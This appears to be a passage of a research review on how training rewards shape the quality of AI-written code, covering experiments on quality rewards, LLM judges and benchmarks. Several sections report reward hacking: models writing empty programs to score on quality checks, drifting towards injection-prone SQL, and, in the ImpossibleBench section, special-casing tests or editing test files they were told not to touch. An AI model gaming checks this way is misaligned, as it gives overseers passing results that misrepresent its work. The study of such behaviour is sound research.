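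The other explanation is that the developers of stronger models also improved their rewards. The companies with the most computing power can also afford more human raters, more detailed rubrics and better tests, and they have had reason to act on complaints about bloated code. If they did so while making their models more capable, ability and code quality would rise together without either causing the other. The uneven results for efficiency and security fit this explanation somewhat better, because a reward mainly improves what it measures, while a general gain in ability should improve every quality to some extent.

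Cleaner training data helped in Improta and colleagues' experiment, and a developer with more resources can filter its data more carefully. Differences in data could therefore produce the same pattern without any change in reward.

All of these explanations predict that the strongest models will write the cleanest code, so the correlation can't distinguish between them. Distinguishing them would require comparing equally capable models trained with different rewards, or models of different ability trained with the same reward. The companies behind the leading models don't publish their rewards in enough detail for anyone to identify such models. Even if they did, thirteen models would provide little evidence, because they also differ in size, data, age and developer.

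The small number of models also makes the weaker correlations very uncertain. By the usual approximation, the plausible range is about −0.99 to −0.87 for the correlation of −0.96, and about −0.38 to 0.69 for the correlation of 0.22 on EvalPerf. The link with efficiency is almost certainly weaker than the link with maintainability, but it could be anything from slightly negative to fairly strong. The approximation also treats the models as independent, which they are not really, since developers borrow each other's methods and several of the models come from the same company.

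An experiment that changes only the reward avoids these problems. Kadam fine-tuned the two Gemma models, and others have run similar experiments. These experiments are better evidence about causes than any comparison between finished models.

### Whether the results apply to long projects

Kadam measured the techniques' effect on maintainability only on short programs. On whole repositories, the study compares techniques by whether the code works and measures quality only for each model's ordinary attempts, so it can't show whether selection would give a large codebase a better structure.

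There is a reason to expect less from selection there. Suppose a project involves ten independent design decisions and a model makes each one well 70% of the time. The chance that it gets all ten right in one run is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Drawing four complete versions of the project and keeping the best raises the chance of a fully sound one to only about 11%. Choosing the best of four options at every decision would raise it to 92%, because each decision would then fail only if all four options were bad:

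(1 − 0.3⁴)¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

A model could be capable of making a good decision at every step and still almost never produce a well-designed project in one run. Selecting among its options at each step would solve this only if the selection rule could recognise a good decision when the model makes it. An analyzer can detect a missing comment immediately, but it may take months of changes before anyone can tell which of two designs was better.

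## Does code quality improve when the reward is changed?

The most direct way to check whether reward design explains low code quality is to train two copies of a model, one rewarded only for passing tests and the other also rewarded for code quality. Comparing both with the original model shows how rewarding only passing tests changed its code.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, made this comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, in sizes of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They used three sets of tasks, each with its own check for flaws:

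- SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks that involve database queries. The check looks for SQL injection, a security flaw that lets an attacker alter a query.
- SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks. The check covers 17 other types of security weakness.
- APPS+ has 2,038 training tasks and 519 test tasks, all algorithmic problems. The check is Mypy, which reports missing or inconsistent data types.

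### What training on tests alone did

SQL injection shows why ordinary tests can miss a serious flaw. Both of these invented lines look up the parcels sent to one country:

```python
# Open to attack
cur.execute(f"SELECT id FROM parcels WHERE country = '{country}'")

# Safe
cur.execute("SELECT id FROM parcels WHERE country = ?", (country,))
```

The first line pastes whatever the user typed into the database command, so an attacker can type commands that the database will run. The second sends the text separately, so the database treats it only as a value. Both return the same parcels for "UK", so both pass a test that looks up British parcels.

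The table shows how many of the 7-billion-parameter model's working programs had no flaws the check could find. The counts are calculated from the pass rates Yao and colleagues report.

| | Before this training | Trained on tests alone | Trained on tests and the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL | 50 of 55 (91%) | 3 of 74 (4%) | 73 of 73 (100%) |
| SecCodePLT+ | 18 of 49 (37%) | 47 of 128 (37%) | 101 of 124 (81%) |
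| APPS+ | 56 of 306 (18%) | 63 of 346 (18%) | 322 of 346 (93%) |

On SecCodePLT+ and APPS+, training with a test-based reward produced more working programs, but the share of programs without flaws didn't change. This is the expected result if the reward doesn't measure quality and so doesn't alter the model's existing coding habits.

On SafeSQL, the model usually wrote safe queries before the training and almost never did afterwards. The share of safe queries also fell for the two smaller models, from 23 of 51 to 5 of 73 for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 17 of 35 to 2 of 66 for the smallest. On SecCodePLT+, the share of code without security flaws fell from 39% to 27% and from 29% to 12% for the same two models, respectively.

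Yao and colleagues report the decline in security but don't explain it. All three models drifted towards unsafe queries, so pasting text into the command probably passed the tests slightly more often, perhaps because it is easier to get right. If both ways of writing a query had passed equally often, the models might have drifted in different directions. But the three models belong to one family and were trained on the same 339 tasks, so their results are not independent.

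This result is the best evidence so far that training on tests can make code worse, not just fail to improve it. Pretraining can't fully explain the unsafe queries, because the 7-billion-parameter model had already learned to write safe ones. But the result covers only one type of flaw in small models. The security check also tends to flag too much code, so some of the code it rejected may have been safe.

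### What adding a quality term achieved

The third version of each model trained with a method called REAL, whose reward combines both goals:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the check finds no flaw and 0 otherwise, and α sets how much quality counts. Code that doesn't run gets −1. Training uses PPO and is otherwise the same as in the version with tests alone.

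The quality term reduced correctness only slightly for the 7-billion-parameter model. With the term, the model produced working code for 85.9% of SafeSQL tasks, compared with 87.1% when trained on tests alone, and for 75.6% of SecCodePLT+ tasks, compared with 78.0%. Both versions solved 66.7% of APPS+ tasks. The reduction was larger for the smallest model on SecCodePLT+, where it produced working code for 58.5% of tasks instead of 73.2%.

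Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, learned to write safe queries. After training with the combined reward, 59 of its 65 working SafeSQL programs had no detectable flaw. So lack of ability does not explain this kind of fault, even in a model this small.

Yao and colleagues also compared the reward with simpler ways of getting maintainable code from the 7-billion-parameter model. Before any further training, 15.8% of its APPS+ programs passed the Mypy check. Asking for maintainable code in the prompt raised this to 23.1%, and supervised fine-tuning on good solutions raised it to 86.9%. RL with the combined reward reached 92.3%. But fine-tuning lowered the share of working programs from 59.0% to 52.6%, while RL raised it.

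These figures make the improvement in maintainability look larger than it is. Code can pass Mypy mostly by stating the types of each function's inputs and output. With those types and an explicit result for unknown countries, `shipping_branches` from the parcel example could pass, but it would still contain three copies of the price per kilogram. The study also graded the finished models with the same checks it used as rewards. Its results show that a model can learn to satisfy Mypy without losing correctness, but not that a person would find the code easier to maintain.

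### Whether better tests would have been enough

Some of the security problems might disappear if the tests checked for attacks. Both security datasets include such tests, so Yao and colleagues trained more copies using those tests, instead of their own check, as the quality part of the reward.

This worked almost as well on SafeSQL. Of the 7-billion model's 72 working programs, 65 had no detectable flaw, compared with 3 of 74 after training on functional tests alone. On SecCodePLT+, which covers a wider range of weaknesses, 52 of 104 working programs were free of flaws, compared with 101 of 124 for the full method. The comparison somewhat favors the full method because the programs were graded with that method's own check.

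Better tests can therefore remove part of the incentive for insecure code without anyone scoring the code itself. How much they remove depends on how many weaknesses have good tests. Masud and colleagues point out that reliable signals from running code are often weak or missing in vulnerability work.

### What happened when only quality counted

In early runs on another dataset, PurpleLLaMA, Yao and colleagues rewarded the model only for quality. It learned to produce empty programs or only comments, since output without code has no code flaws.

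Performance did not always collapse this way in the later experiments. With a quality-only reward, the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 56.5% of the APPS+ tasks, down from 59.0% before training. The smallest model passed the Mypy check on 99.8% of tasks but wrote working code for only 4.4%, down from 19.7%. A stronger model may keep writing programs that attempt the task because it can make them pass the quality check, while a weaker one may get a higher reward by not attempting the task.

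A combined reward can still leave some of this incentive. Under REAL's formula, an empty program that fails every test scores α and a working program with one detected flaw scores 1 − α, so the empty program scores higher when α is above 0.5. Multiplying the quality score by the test result, as in the λ example, avoids this.

### Whether people preferred the code

Robeyns and Aitchison checked their results with both people and analyzers. They used GRPO to train three small models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and OLMo 2 1B), and trained a control version of each without the quality term. Standard benchmark problems were too simple to show differences in quality, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 200 new ones on subjects such as error handling and data structures.

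Their reward is

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

Format is 1 when the answer is a single well-formed block of code, and correctness is the share of tests passed. The quality score depends on what the analyzers find:

quality = 1 / (1 + W)

W is the sum of the findings' severity weights, which range from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical finding, with 1 for low severity and 2.5 for medium. A program with one low-severity finding scores 0.5, and adding a medium-severity finding lowers its score to 0.22.

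These weights heavily favor tidiness. A program with no findings that fails every test scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70. A program that passes every test but has one medium finding scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.286, or about 0.64. The broken program therefore gets the higher reward, which is the danger of adding scores together that Masud and colleagues describe.

| | Quality, control | Quality, with quality term | Correctness, control | Correctness, with quality term |
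|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Code quality rose in all three models on problems they had not trained on. Correctness rose in Qwen and barely changed in Llama, but fell by more than a quarter in OLMo. The paper's conclusion that quality improved "without any degradation" in correctness therefore doesn't hold for OLMo. OLMo was also the weakest of the three, and a model that often fails the tests has the most to gain from writing tidy code that still fails them.

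The human comparison covers only Qwen. Evaluators saw 159 pairs of solutions, one from each version of the model in random order, and chose the solution they thought was higher quality. They preferred the version trained with the quality term in 78.6% of pairs, with a margin of error from 71.6% to 84.3%. So the change was visible to people and not just an artefact of the analyzers. The preferred version also wrote shorter code on average, so the evaluators weren't simply rewarding length.

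The result is less conclusive than it looks, for two reasons. The version with the quality term passed 69% of the tests and the control passed 57%, so evaluators may sometimes have chosen code because it seemed more likely to work. They also judged each pair by reading it, which makes type annotations and the absence of unused imports easy to spot, but nobody had to change the code later to find out whether it was easier to maintain.

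The experiment nevertheless supports the claim that changing the reward can improve a small model's code on short problems, as judged by a quality measure that was not part of the reward.

### Whether fewer warnings meant better code

Kadam ran a similar test on larger and newer models, with more ways to measure the result. The experiment retrained two versions of Gemma 4, one with 31 billion weights and one with 26 billion, by three methods that all use tests and analyzers:

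- Supervised fine-tuning showed the model solutions that passed their tests and had no analyzer warnings.
- DPO, a method that learns from pairs of answers, taught it to prefer the solution with fewer warnings when both passed.
- RL with GRPO rewarded solutions that passed the tests and had no warnings.

Each retrained model then wrote four solutions for each task, and the analyzers picked one. A fair comparison also gives the original model four attempts per task and uses the same selection method.

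| | 31B: issues | Complexity | Judge | 26B: issues | Complexity | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 alone | 19.23 | 8.86 | 4.48 | 20.65 | 9.91 | 4.27 |
| Fine-tuning and best-of-4 | 16.73 | 8.46 | 4.54 | 18.08 | 9.61 | 4.37 |
| DPO and best-of-4 | 15.08 | 8.73 | 4.51 | 16.68 | 9.71 | 4.19 |
| RL and best-of-4 | 12.93 | 8.39 | 4.51 | 13.96 | 9.37 | 4.44 |

RL removed about a third of the remaining issues per thousand lines on both models. The judge's score stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 on the 31-billion-parameter model and rose by 0.17 on the smaller one, more than the margin of error. Complexity fell by about 5% on both models, which is within the margin of error. Human raters scored the RL models' code 0.07 points higher than best-of-4's, also within the margin of about 0.26.

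Most of the gain in the judge's score came from best-of-4 selection. The original 31-billion-parameter model scored 3.74 on its first attempt and 4.48 with selection alone. RL and selection together gave 4.51, so RL can account for only 0.03 of the 0.77-point gain. Comparing the RL model's best-of-4 result with the original model's first attempt would have hidden the effect of selection and shown only a large overall improvement, with issues also falling from 26.52 to 12.93.

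The most likely reason is the same as for the analyzer loop. Once a program has no warnings left, simplifying its structure earns the model no more reward. The selection step also uses the same analyzers, so it had probably already produced much of the improvement that this reward could teach.

The results can also be read less pessimistically. The judge already gave 4.5 out of 5, which left little room for a higher score, and the rise on the smaller model suggests that the effect wasn't entirely cosmetic. The margin of error on the human ratings is also wide enough to hide a modest gain. The data rule out a large improvement in how readable the judge found the code, but they don't show that RL changed nothing beyond the warnings.

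The security results follow the same pattern. On the Stack Overflow prompts, RL lowered the share of solutions with a security warning from 35.6% to 27.7% on the 31-billion-parameter model and from 38.3% to 28.9% on the other model. On CWEval and BaxBench, which test whether code both works and is secure, neither model's score changed by more than the margin of error.

The Stack Overflow prompts also test default behaviour more closely than the maintainability tasks do. On these prompts, the share of solutions with at least one maintainability issue fell from 73.6% to 63.0% for the 31-billion-parameter model and from 73.3% to 60.9% for the 26-billion-parameter one. So the trained models wrote somewhat cleaner code without being specifically asked to, although most solutions still had an issue.

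RL's effect on correctness is unclear. On HumanEval+, the 31-billion-parameter model's pass rate was 88.3% with RL, compared with 94.0% for best-of-4 alone, while the 26-billion-parameter model's rose from 86.4% to 92.9%. On recent programming contests, neither model's results clearly changed. The contests are the better guide because their problems are new to the models, but a loss of up to about six points could go undetected.

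Kadam's experiment did not include a copy of the model trained with RL on tests alone. It can therefore show what RL on both tests and the analyzer adds to selection, but not how much of the change comes from the analyzer term. The fine-tuned version provides a little more evidence, because it learned from the same two signals by imitation and removed less than half as many issues as the RL version.

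Published training methods don't reliably do better. Ten of the 66 techniques that Kadam compared on the 31-billion-parameter model were published training methods. Seven of the ten improved every measure of their target over a single attempt by the original model. Three did so against the best of two attempts, and none did against the best of about four. The comparison with two is fairer because most of these trained models use only one attempt. Even so, generating a second solution and keeping the better one often achieves as much as retraining.

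### Whether rewards can make code faster

When the goal is efficiency, the reward can come from running the program. In *Afterburner*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B to speed up a given program or write a fast one from a problem description alone. They trained one copy by supervised fine-tuning on pairs of slow and fast human solutions, and another with GRPO on 984 problems.

The GRPO reward is a weighted sum of scores for format, correctness and efficiency. The correctness score is 1 if the model repairs a broken program, 0.5 if a working program still works, −0.5 if a broken program stays broken and −1 if the model breaks a working one. The efficiency score for running time is

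efficiency = tanh((old time − new time) / old time)

where tanh is a function that keeps the score between −1 and 1. Cutting the time from ten seconds to five scores 0.46, and doubling it to twenty scores −0.76.

With equal weights, this reward protects correctness reasonably well. A model that breaks a working program but makes it finish almost instantly gets −1 + 0.76 = −0.24, while one that leaves the program working at the same speed gets 0.5. Like Robeyns and Aitchison's reward, this one adds the correctness and speed scores, but here the penalty for broken code is large enough to outweigh the speed bonus.

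In the evaluation, each model had ten rounds to improve its code, with time and memory measured after every round. The speed score is the average share of human solutions that the model's program matched or beat.

| | Working programs | Speed score | Memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.7% | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| GRPO | 61.7% | 45.2% | 48.1% |

Some of the GRPO model's higher speed score comes from solving more problems. If the score counts failed programs as zero, the fine-tuned model's working programs beat about 55% of human solutions on average, and the GRPO model's beat about 73%. The GRPO model therefore seems to write faster programs as well as more working ones, although the two models did not solve exactly the same problems.

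The improvement depends only partly on the measurements the model receives while it works. After four rounds, the GRPO model had a speed score of 40.8% with the measurements and 34.2% without them, which is still higher than the fine-tuned model's 26.6% with them. The training seems to have taught the model something about writing fast code, as well as how to respond to feedback.

GRPO also made the results more extreme. After eight rounds, 8.0% of the trained model's programs ran faster than every human solution, compared with 0.7% for the original Qwen. But 7.3% ran slower than every human solution, up from 0.3%. Du and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since RL lets a model try approaches that don't appear in its examples.

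The experiment is weaker evidence about the code a model writes by default, because the prompt always asked for efficient code. GRPO with the efficiency term clearly did better than imitation, but some of that advantage may come from RL in general, since no copy of the model was trained with RL on correctness alone.

Even running time is not a perfectly reliable reward. In measurements that Kadam cites, running times varied by about 12% between runs. A program that happened to run 12% faster would get an efficiency score of 0.12 without being any more efficient, and GRPO would magnify that difference if the group's solutions were otherwise equally good. Another study in the same review found that timing noise could make RL fail altogether.

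### Whether a reward can learn what developers value

A reward model trained on developers' decisions could cover more of what static analyzers miss. As a precursor, *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2024) trained a reward model to predict a static analyzer's score for AI-written unit tests. Such a model can score incomplete code that an analyzer can't process, but it still learns the analyzer's definition of quality.

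*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) instead trains reward models on developers' code changes. It collects single-file changes from GitHub in which a developer improved one quality, such as readability, security or speed, and treats the version after the change as better. With other sources, this produced more than 350,000 pairs in eight programming languages. The reward models learn to give the better version a higher score, and a prompt specifies which quality to score.

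The test set contains only GitHub changes written between June 2019 and January 2021, from pull requests that were merged and never reverted. Its judgments of which program is better therefore come from ordinary project work before AI-written code became common. The table shows how often three versions of the 8-billion-parameter model picked the better program, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Trained on | Correctness pairs | Readability and maintainability pairs |
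|---|---|---|
| All five qualities | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| Readability and maintainability only | 76.6% | 71.1% |

A model that learned only to recognise correct code was not much better than chance at recognising readable code. Existing reward models had the same weakness. For example, AceCodeRM-32B, which specialises in code, chose the better program on 73.7% of the correctness pairs but only 46.4% of the readability pairs. The largest Themis model, with 32 billion weights, reached 87.6% on the readability pairs. So a learned reward probably has to be trained on examples of readability to cover it.

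Paul and colleagues did not use these scores to train a model that writes code. Choosing between two versions of a human-written file is also easier than grading code from a model trained to earn a high score. They tested the reward models on deceptive code, but only for correctness, where the largest model chose correctly in 81% to 83% of cases. It is unknown how well that model would judge code that only looks readable.

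Training on single-file changes also limits what a reward model can learn about design. The model can learn to prefer a clearer function or a better name, but rarely to detect that a new function duplicates one in another file. None of these experiments rewards a model for organising a whole repository well, so they don't show whether a better reward would fix the structural problems that agents create over many changes.

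### What is known about production models

The models in these training experiments have between 0.5 and 31 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are short. Commercial coding agents are more capable and work on whole repositories. They may generate more good solutions for a reward to reinforce, but they can also make design mistakes that no analyzer detects.

Cognition's and Cosine's statements about rewarding quality suggest that developers of commercial agents take the problem seriously, but they don't show how much a quality reward helps. Measuring that would require the same kind of controlled experiment.

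Comparing one model release with the next can't show whether a change in reward improved code quality, because the new release may also have a different base model, more training data and better tools.

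## What happens when a measure of quality becomes the target?

If test-based rewards cause poor code, a better reward can fix the problem only if developers can measure quality well enough to train on the measurement. A score that works for comparing finished models can still be a bad reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the code.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually summarized as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Among programs that people wrote without thinking about Pylint, those with few warnings are probably tidier on the whole. Once developers reward a model for writing code with few warnings, training also reinforces ways of avoiding warnings that have nothing to do with tidiness, such as leaving out code. The link between the score and quality then weakens.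 Raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure is called gaming. A model can do this without intending to, as long as some of its attempts happen upon an easier way to earn the reward.

### Why passing a static analyzer is not enough

Developers often reject code that an analyzer accepts. In *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?*, Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens with CORE, a tool that repairs code flagged by an analyzer. GPT-3.5 wrote ten revisions of each flagged file using CodeQL's advice on the warning, and CORE discarded those that still triggered the warning. Fifteen developers with one to three years of experience reviewed the remaining 2,397 revisions, which covered 453 Python files, and rejected 55.11% of them.

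One CodeQL warning concerns classes that add fields to a parent class without updating the method that decides whether two objects are equal. A good fix compares the new fields and also calls the parent's comparison method. Some revisions compared only the new fields, which was enough to remove the warning. Others fixed the comparison but also rewrote an unrelated method.

The 55% shows that the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a developer would accept the code, but it does not measure how often the model gamed the check. Reviewers had instructions to reject revisions with unrelated changes, such as renamed variables, even when those revisions properly fixed the warning. Only one person judged each revision, and the study used GPT-3.5, an old model, without training it on CodeQL's warnings.

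Following a check's advice is sometimes questionable. Another CodeQL check flags code that reads the first line of a file without allowing for an empty file. In Wadhwa and colleagues' example fix, the new code catches the error and silently skips the file. That may be right in some projects, but in others an empty file means that something has gone wrong and someone should be told. A reward based on this check would give the fix full credit in either case.

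Analyzers can also overestimate the security of AI-written code. Kadam cites a re-evaluation in which they did so by a factor of 7 to 21, and in which 37% to 60% of the "secure" programs did not work.

The Maintainability Index, an older formula that Radon still reports, has a simpler flaw. One common version is

MI = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln L) / 171

where V grows with the number of symbols in the code, CC is cyclomatic complexity and L is the number of lines. Every term subtracts something for additional code. A 100-line program with a V of 3,000 and a CC of 7 scores about 31, and a ten-line program with a V of 200 and a CC of 2 scores about 62. A single line with a V of 1 and a CC of 1 scores 99.9, whatever it does. In a study of research software that Kadam cites, effectively empty output scored 100% and had no code smells.

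### How far LLM judges agree with people

An LLM judge can notice a misleading name or a pointless function, so it might avoid some of these failures. But studies of whether judges agree with people have produced very different results. In *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025), ten models rated the readability of 656 code samples that people had already rated. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. An older statistical model reached 0.31 on the Java samples.

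Kadam's judge, by contrast, had a rank correlation of 0.79 with Kadam's own ratings. Three more engineers later rated 114 of the same pieces of code. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the judge's scores and 0.62 with the average of the two earlier human raters, so the judge's scores matched theirs about as closely as the earlier raters' did.

The strength of the judge probably explains much of the difference. Six of the ten models that Ouédraogo and colleagues tested have only 4 to 7 billion parameters, and the others are from the generation of GPT-4o, whereas Kadam used Opus 5.5. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol the best simple prompt from the earlier study and averaged three scores per sample. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with people's ratings on the dataset that had supplied the Python samples. The comparison is not exact, because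 that dataset also contains Java and CUDA. People find the CUDA samples much harder to read, so a judge can raise its correlation somewhat just by giving them low scores.

The choice of samples also affects the correlation. People rated only 1.7% of the Python samples as unreadable, so there were few large differences for a judge to find. Kadam's samples, by contrast, came from models of very different ability and included broken programs. By the standard formula for a restricted range, a correlation of 0.79 would fall to about 0.54 if quality varied half as much, and to 0.31 if it varied a quarter as much. A narrow range could explain a large drop, but is unlikely to explain a drop to 0.02.

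Length bias may have contributed as well. LLM judges tend to give longer answers higher scores. Kadam corrected for this, but Ouédraogo and colleagues did not. People seem to rate longer code lower. In all six datasets that Wang and Barr used, samples with more statements got lower human ratings, with an average correlation of −0.36, so a judge that favors length would agree less with those ratings. The judges in the earlier study also mentioned comments more often than any other feature (24% of all mentions, compared with 10% for complexity). Neither comparison isolates the effect of length, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

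Finally, Kadam's human raters all work at one company and may share its standards. More than 5,000 developers rated the dataset that contains the Python samples, and each rated only part of it.

Even a strong AI judge is much better at spotting obvious damage than at ranking ordinary code. Wang and Barr made 13 kinds of harmful change to classes from well-maintained projects, such as shortening names or inserting unrelated code. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the damaged version a lower score in 95.5% of the Java cases and 92.7% of the Python ones. On ordinary code, the correlation between its scores and human ratings ranged from 0.21 to 0.76, depending on the dataset. One three-statement sample ranked near the 15th percentile of its dataset in the human ratings and near the 85th in GPT-6.1 Sol's. The judge gave this sample 18 out of 20 even after pointing out its one-letter name, unexplained numbers and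 long last line.

This weakness matters for training because GRPO compares several solutions that the same model wrote for one task, and these will often differ only subtly. Random variation in the scores makes the problem worse, and GRPO can magnify that variation. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), models' scores varied between repeated runs in 9% to 15% of cases. Since superficial edits can change a judge's score, a model in training could also learn to make those edits.

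### How often models exploit the tests

Tests are harder to satisfy with empty code, but a model can still pass them without doing what the task asks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the task description. For example, a task may ask for a count that is really 2, while the altered test expects 3. Models were instructed to follow the description and report faulty tests, so any solution that passes must have broken those instructions.

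GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which a single expected result was wrong, but only 2.9% of the equivalent tasks built from short programming problems. These figures include both code written to recognise a particular test and other ways of passing. On the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong result, OpenAI's models mostly wrote such code, whereas the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files, which they had been told not to do.

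More capable models generally exploited the tests more often on the SWE-bench tasks, but not within every family. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 did so less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while OpenAI's newer models improved less. The comparison includes no models released after 2025, so it doesn't show how today's models would behave.

The rates also depend heavily on the setting. On short problems with contradictory tests, a strict prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version of those tasks, letting the model stop and ask for human help cut it from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but models could still write code that recognises the test.

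ImpossibleBench shows that models will exploit tests they can see, so a developer who uses visible tests as a reward risks reinforcing this behaviour. The benchmark measures finished models, so it can't show that a test-based reward taught them to do it. An analyzer would be little help in catching these exploits, since a line that returns 8.50 for a five-kilogram British parcel is short and triggers no warnings. LLM monitors caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

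### How far human reviewers agree

Such shortcuts are less likely to satisfy human reviewers, but training needs more judgments than people can supply. Du and colleagues trained their model on 984 problems. With eight solutions to each problem, one pass produces 7,872 programs. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each program would need about 394 hours, or ten working weeks.

Reviewers also disagree, though how much depends on who they are and what they rate. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) reports an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect, among Java developers with similar backgrounds. They agreed more on whether the code separated its functions logically (0.81) than on whether it used familiar patterns (0.53). In the earlier studies it cites, individual ratings correlated with the average at only about 0.5. Kadam's two main raters had an agreement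 of 0.63, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), however, developers did not agree consistently about AI-written Java, even after assessing specific aspects of it. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* concludes that up to a third of the evaluations in the readability data it examined were self-contradictory.

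In *Personalization of Code Readability Evaluation Based on LLM Using Collaborative Filtering* (2024), nine people rated the same code from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9. Suppose that one solution is really half a point better than another, and that the rating errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If the reward is a single rating and a different person rates each solution, the better one gets the higher reward only about 65% of the time. With nine raters per solution, this rises to 88%, at nine times the cost. Having one person compare both solutions should be more reliable than using separate raters, because a strict reviewer is strict about both.

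Clearer criteria may also help. *Multilingual Code Evaluation with LLM as a Judge* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI-written code to ambiguous guidelines.

### What a usable quality reward needs

A program that doesn't work should earn nothing for its quality. This requirement has the strongest support of those that follow from these failures. When Yao and colleagues rewarded models only for quality, the models learned to write empty programs, which would have scored full marks on the Maintainability Index. Multiplying the quality score by the test result removes that incentive, but the tests have to be thorough. Kadam's analyzer loop sometimes broke working code even though its revisions passed the example tests. ImpossibleBench's results suggest that the model should not be able to read or edit the tests that decide its reward.

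The reward should also combine several signals that fail in different ways. CORE offers some evidence for this. It used GPT-4 as a second filter after CodeQL, and developers rejected 48% of the revisions that GPT-4 rated most highly, compared with 55% before that filter. The filter kept 86% of the revisions that developers accepted, but also 63% of those they rejected. The second signal therefore helped only a little, and CORE used it to select code, not to train a model. Robeyns and Aitchison trained on several analyzers and people preferred the result, but they did not compare it with training on one. Adding more analyzers may do little if they all overlook structure. The claim that several signals make a reward harder to game therefore rests mostly on reasoning, and Kadam lists how to combine them with a correctness requirement as an open question.

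Developers should evaluate the trained model with a measure that wasn't used in its reward. Kadam compared 29 techniques for improving security with best-of-n. 23 produced fewer warnings from a security detector, but only six did better on CWEval, which tests whether code both works and resists attack. Judged by the detector alone, most of the techniques would have looked successful. An independent measure can reveal gaming, though it doesn't prevent it. It would probably become less useful for this if a team kept choosing whichever training run scored best on it, because it would then be a target too.

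The last requirement is that a model can't escape the penalty for poor code by writing less code. The empty programs show that models can escape it this way, but only reasoning supports the remedies. Counting warnings per thousand lines instead of in total would let a model lower its penalty by adding lines. A 60-line program with three warnings has 50 per thousand lines, and 60 lines of padding that triggers no warnings would halve that figure.

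It would be safer to count total warnings and compare only solutions that pass the same thorough tests, since a shorter program then does at least the tested part of the job. The model could still shorten its code by leaving out things the tests don't cover, such as documentation or a clear error for an unknown country. A rubric could require these for each task, much as FrontierCode grades quality alongside functional requirements, but somebody would have to write one for every task in the training set.

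## When can a benchmark change how models write code?

A measure of code quality affects how models write code only if model developers train on it, and a popular benchmark can give them a reason to. SWE-bench seems to have done this for bug fixing. In *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, a developer hopes for a benchmark that would do the same for code quality. The post points out that programs can check many aspects of quality, such as duplicated code and oversized functions, which makes these aspects well suited to post-training.

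### How a benchmark could reach a model's habits

A benchmark can only affect a model through a series of decisions by developers:

1. Developers compare their models on the benchmark, because customers, investors or rivals pay attention to the score. If only researchers read the results, the process stops here.
2. They build training tasks and graders that resemble the benchmark. They can't do this if grading one solution takes an expert an hour. They may also train on the benchmark's own tasks, deliberately or by accident, which raises the score but teaches the model little else.
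3. The reward shifts towards code that does well on the benchmark. The shift may be too small to matter next to the reward for passing tests, or models may find a way to game the grader.
4. The model's default behaviour follows the reward. This fails if the model learns the new habit only for prompts that look like the training tasks.

A score can rise even when one of these steps fails. The model may have seen the answers, or its developers may have given it better tools for the test. A rising score on a quality benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that ordinary users get better code.

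### What happened with SWE-bench

When Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench in October 2023, the best model they tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By September 1, 2026, according to Kadam, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 97.00% and the third-best model scored 96.20%. Part of the rise comes from Verified being an easier and fairer test, since engineers checked 1,699 of the original tasks and kept only 500.

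Another part comes from the harness, or scaffold. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. Still, neither difference comes close to explaining a rise from 2% to 97%.

Developers used SWE-bench Verified to compare their models with one another's. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as a standard metric in announcements of leading models.

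SWE-bench was also easy to imitate. Its creators collected merged pull requests that fixed a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then rolled the code back to before each fix and used the tests as the grader. Anyone can repeat this with other repositories, and the graders take almost no extra work because the projects' developers have already written them. One public collection has more than 21,000 such Python tasks, intended for both RL and evaluation. Masud and colleagues list several systems that train on repository tests, so people have certainly trained models on SWE-bench-like tasks in published research.

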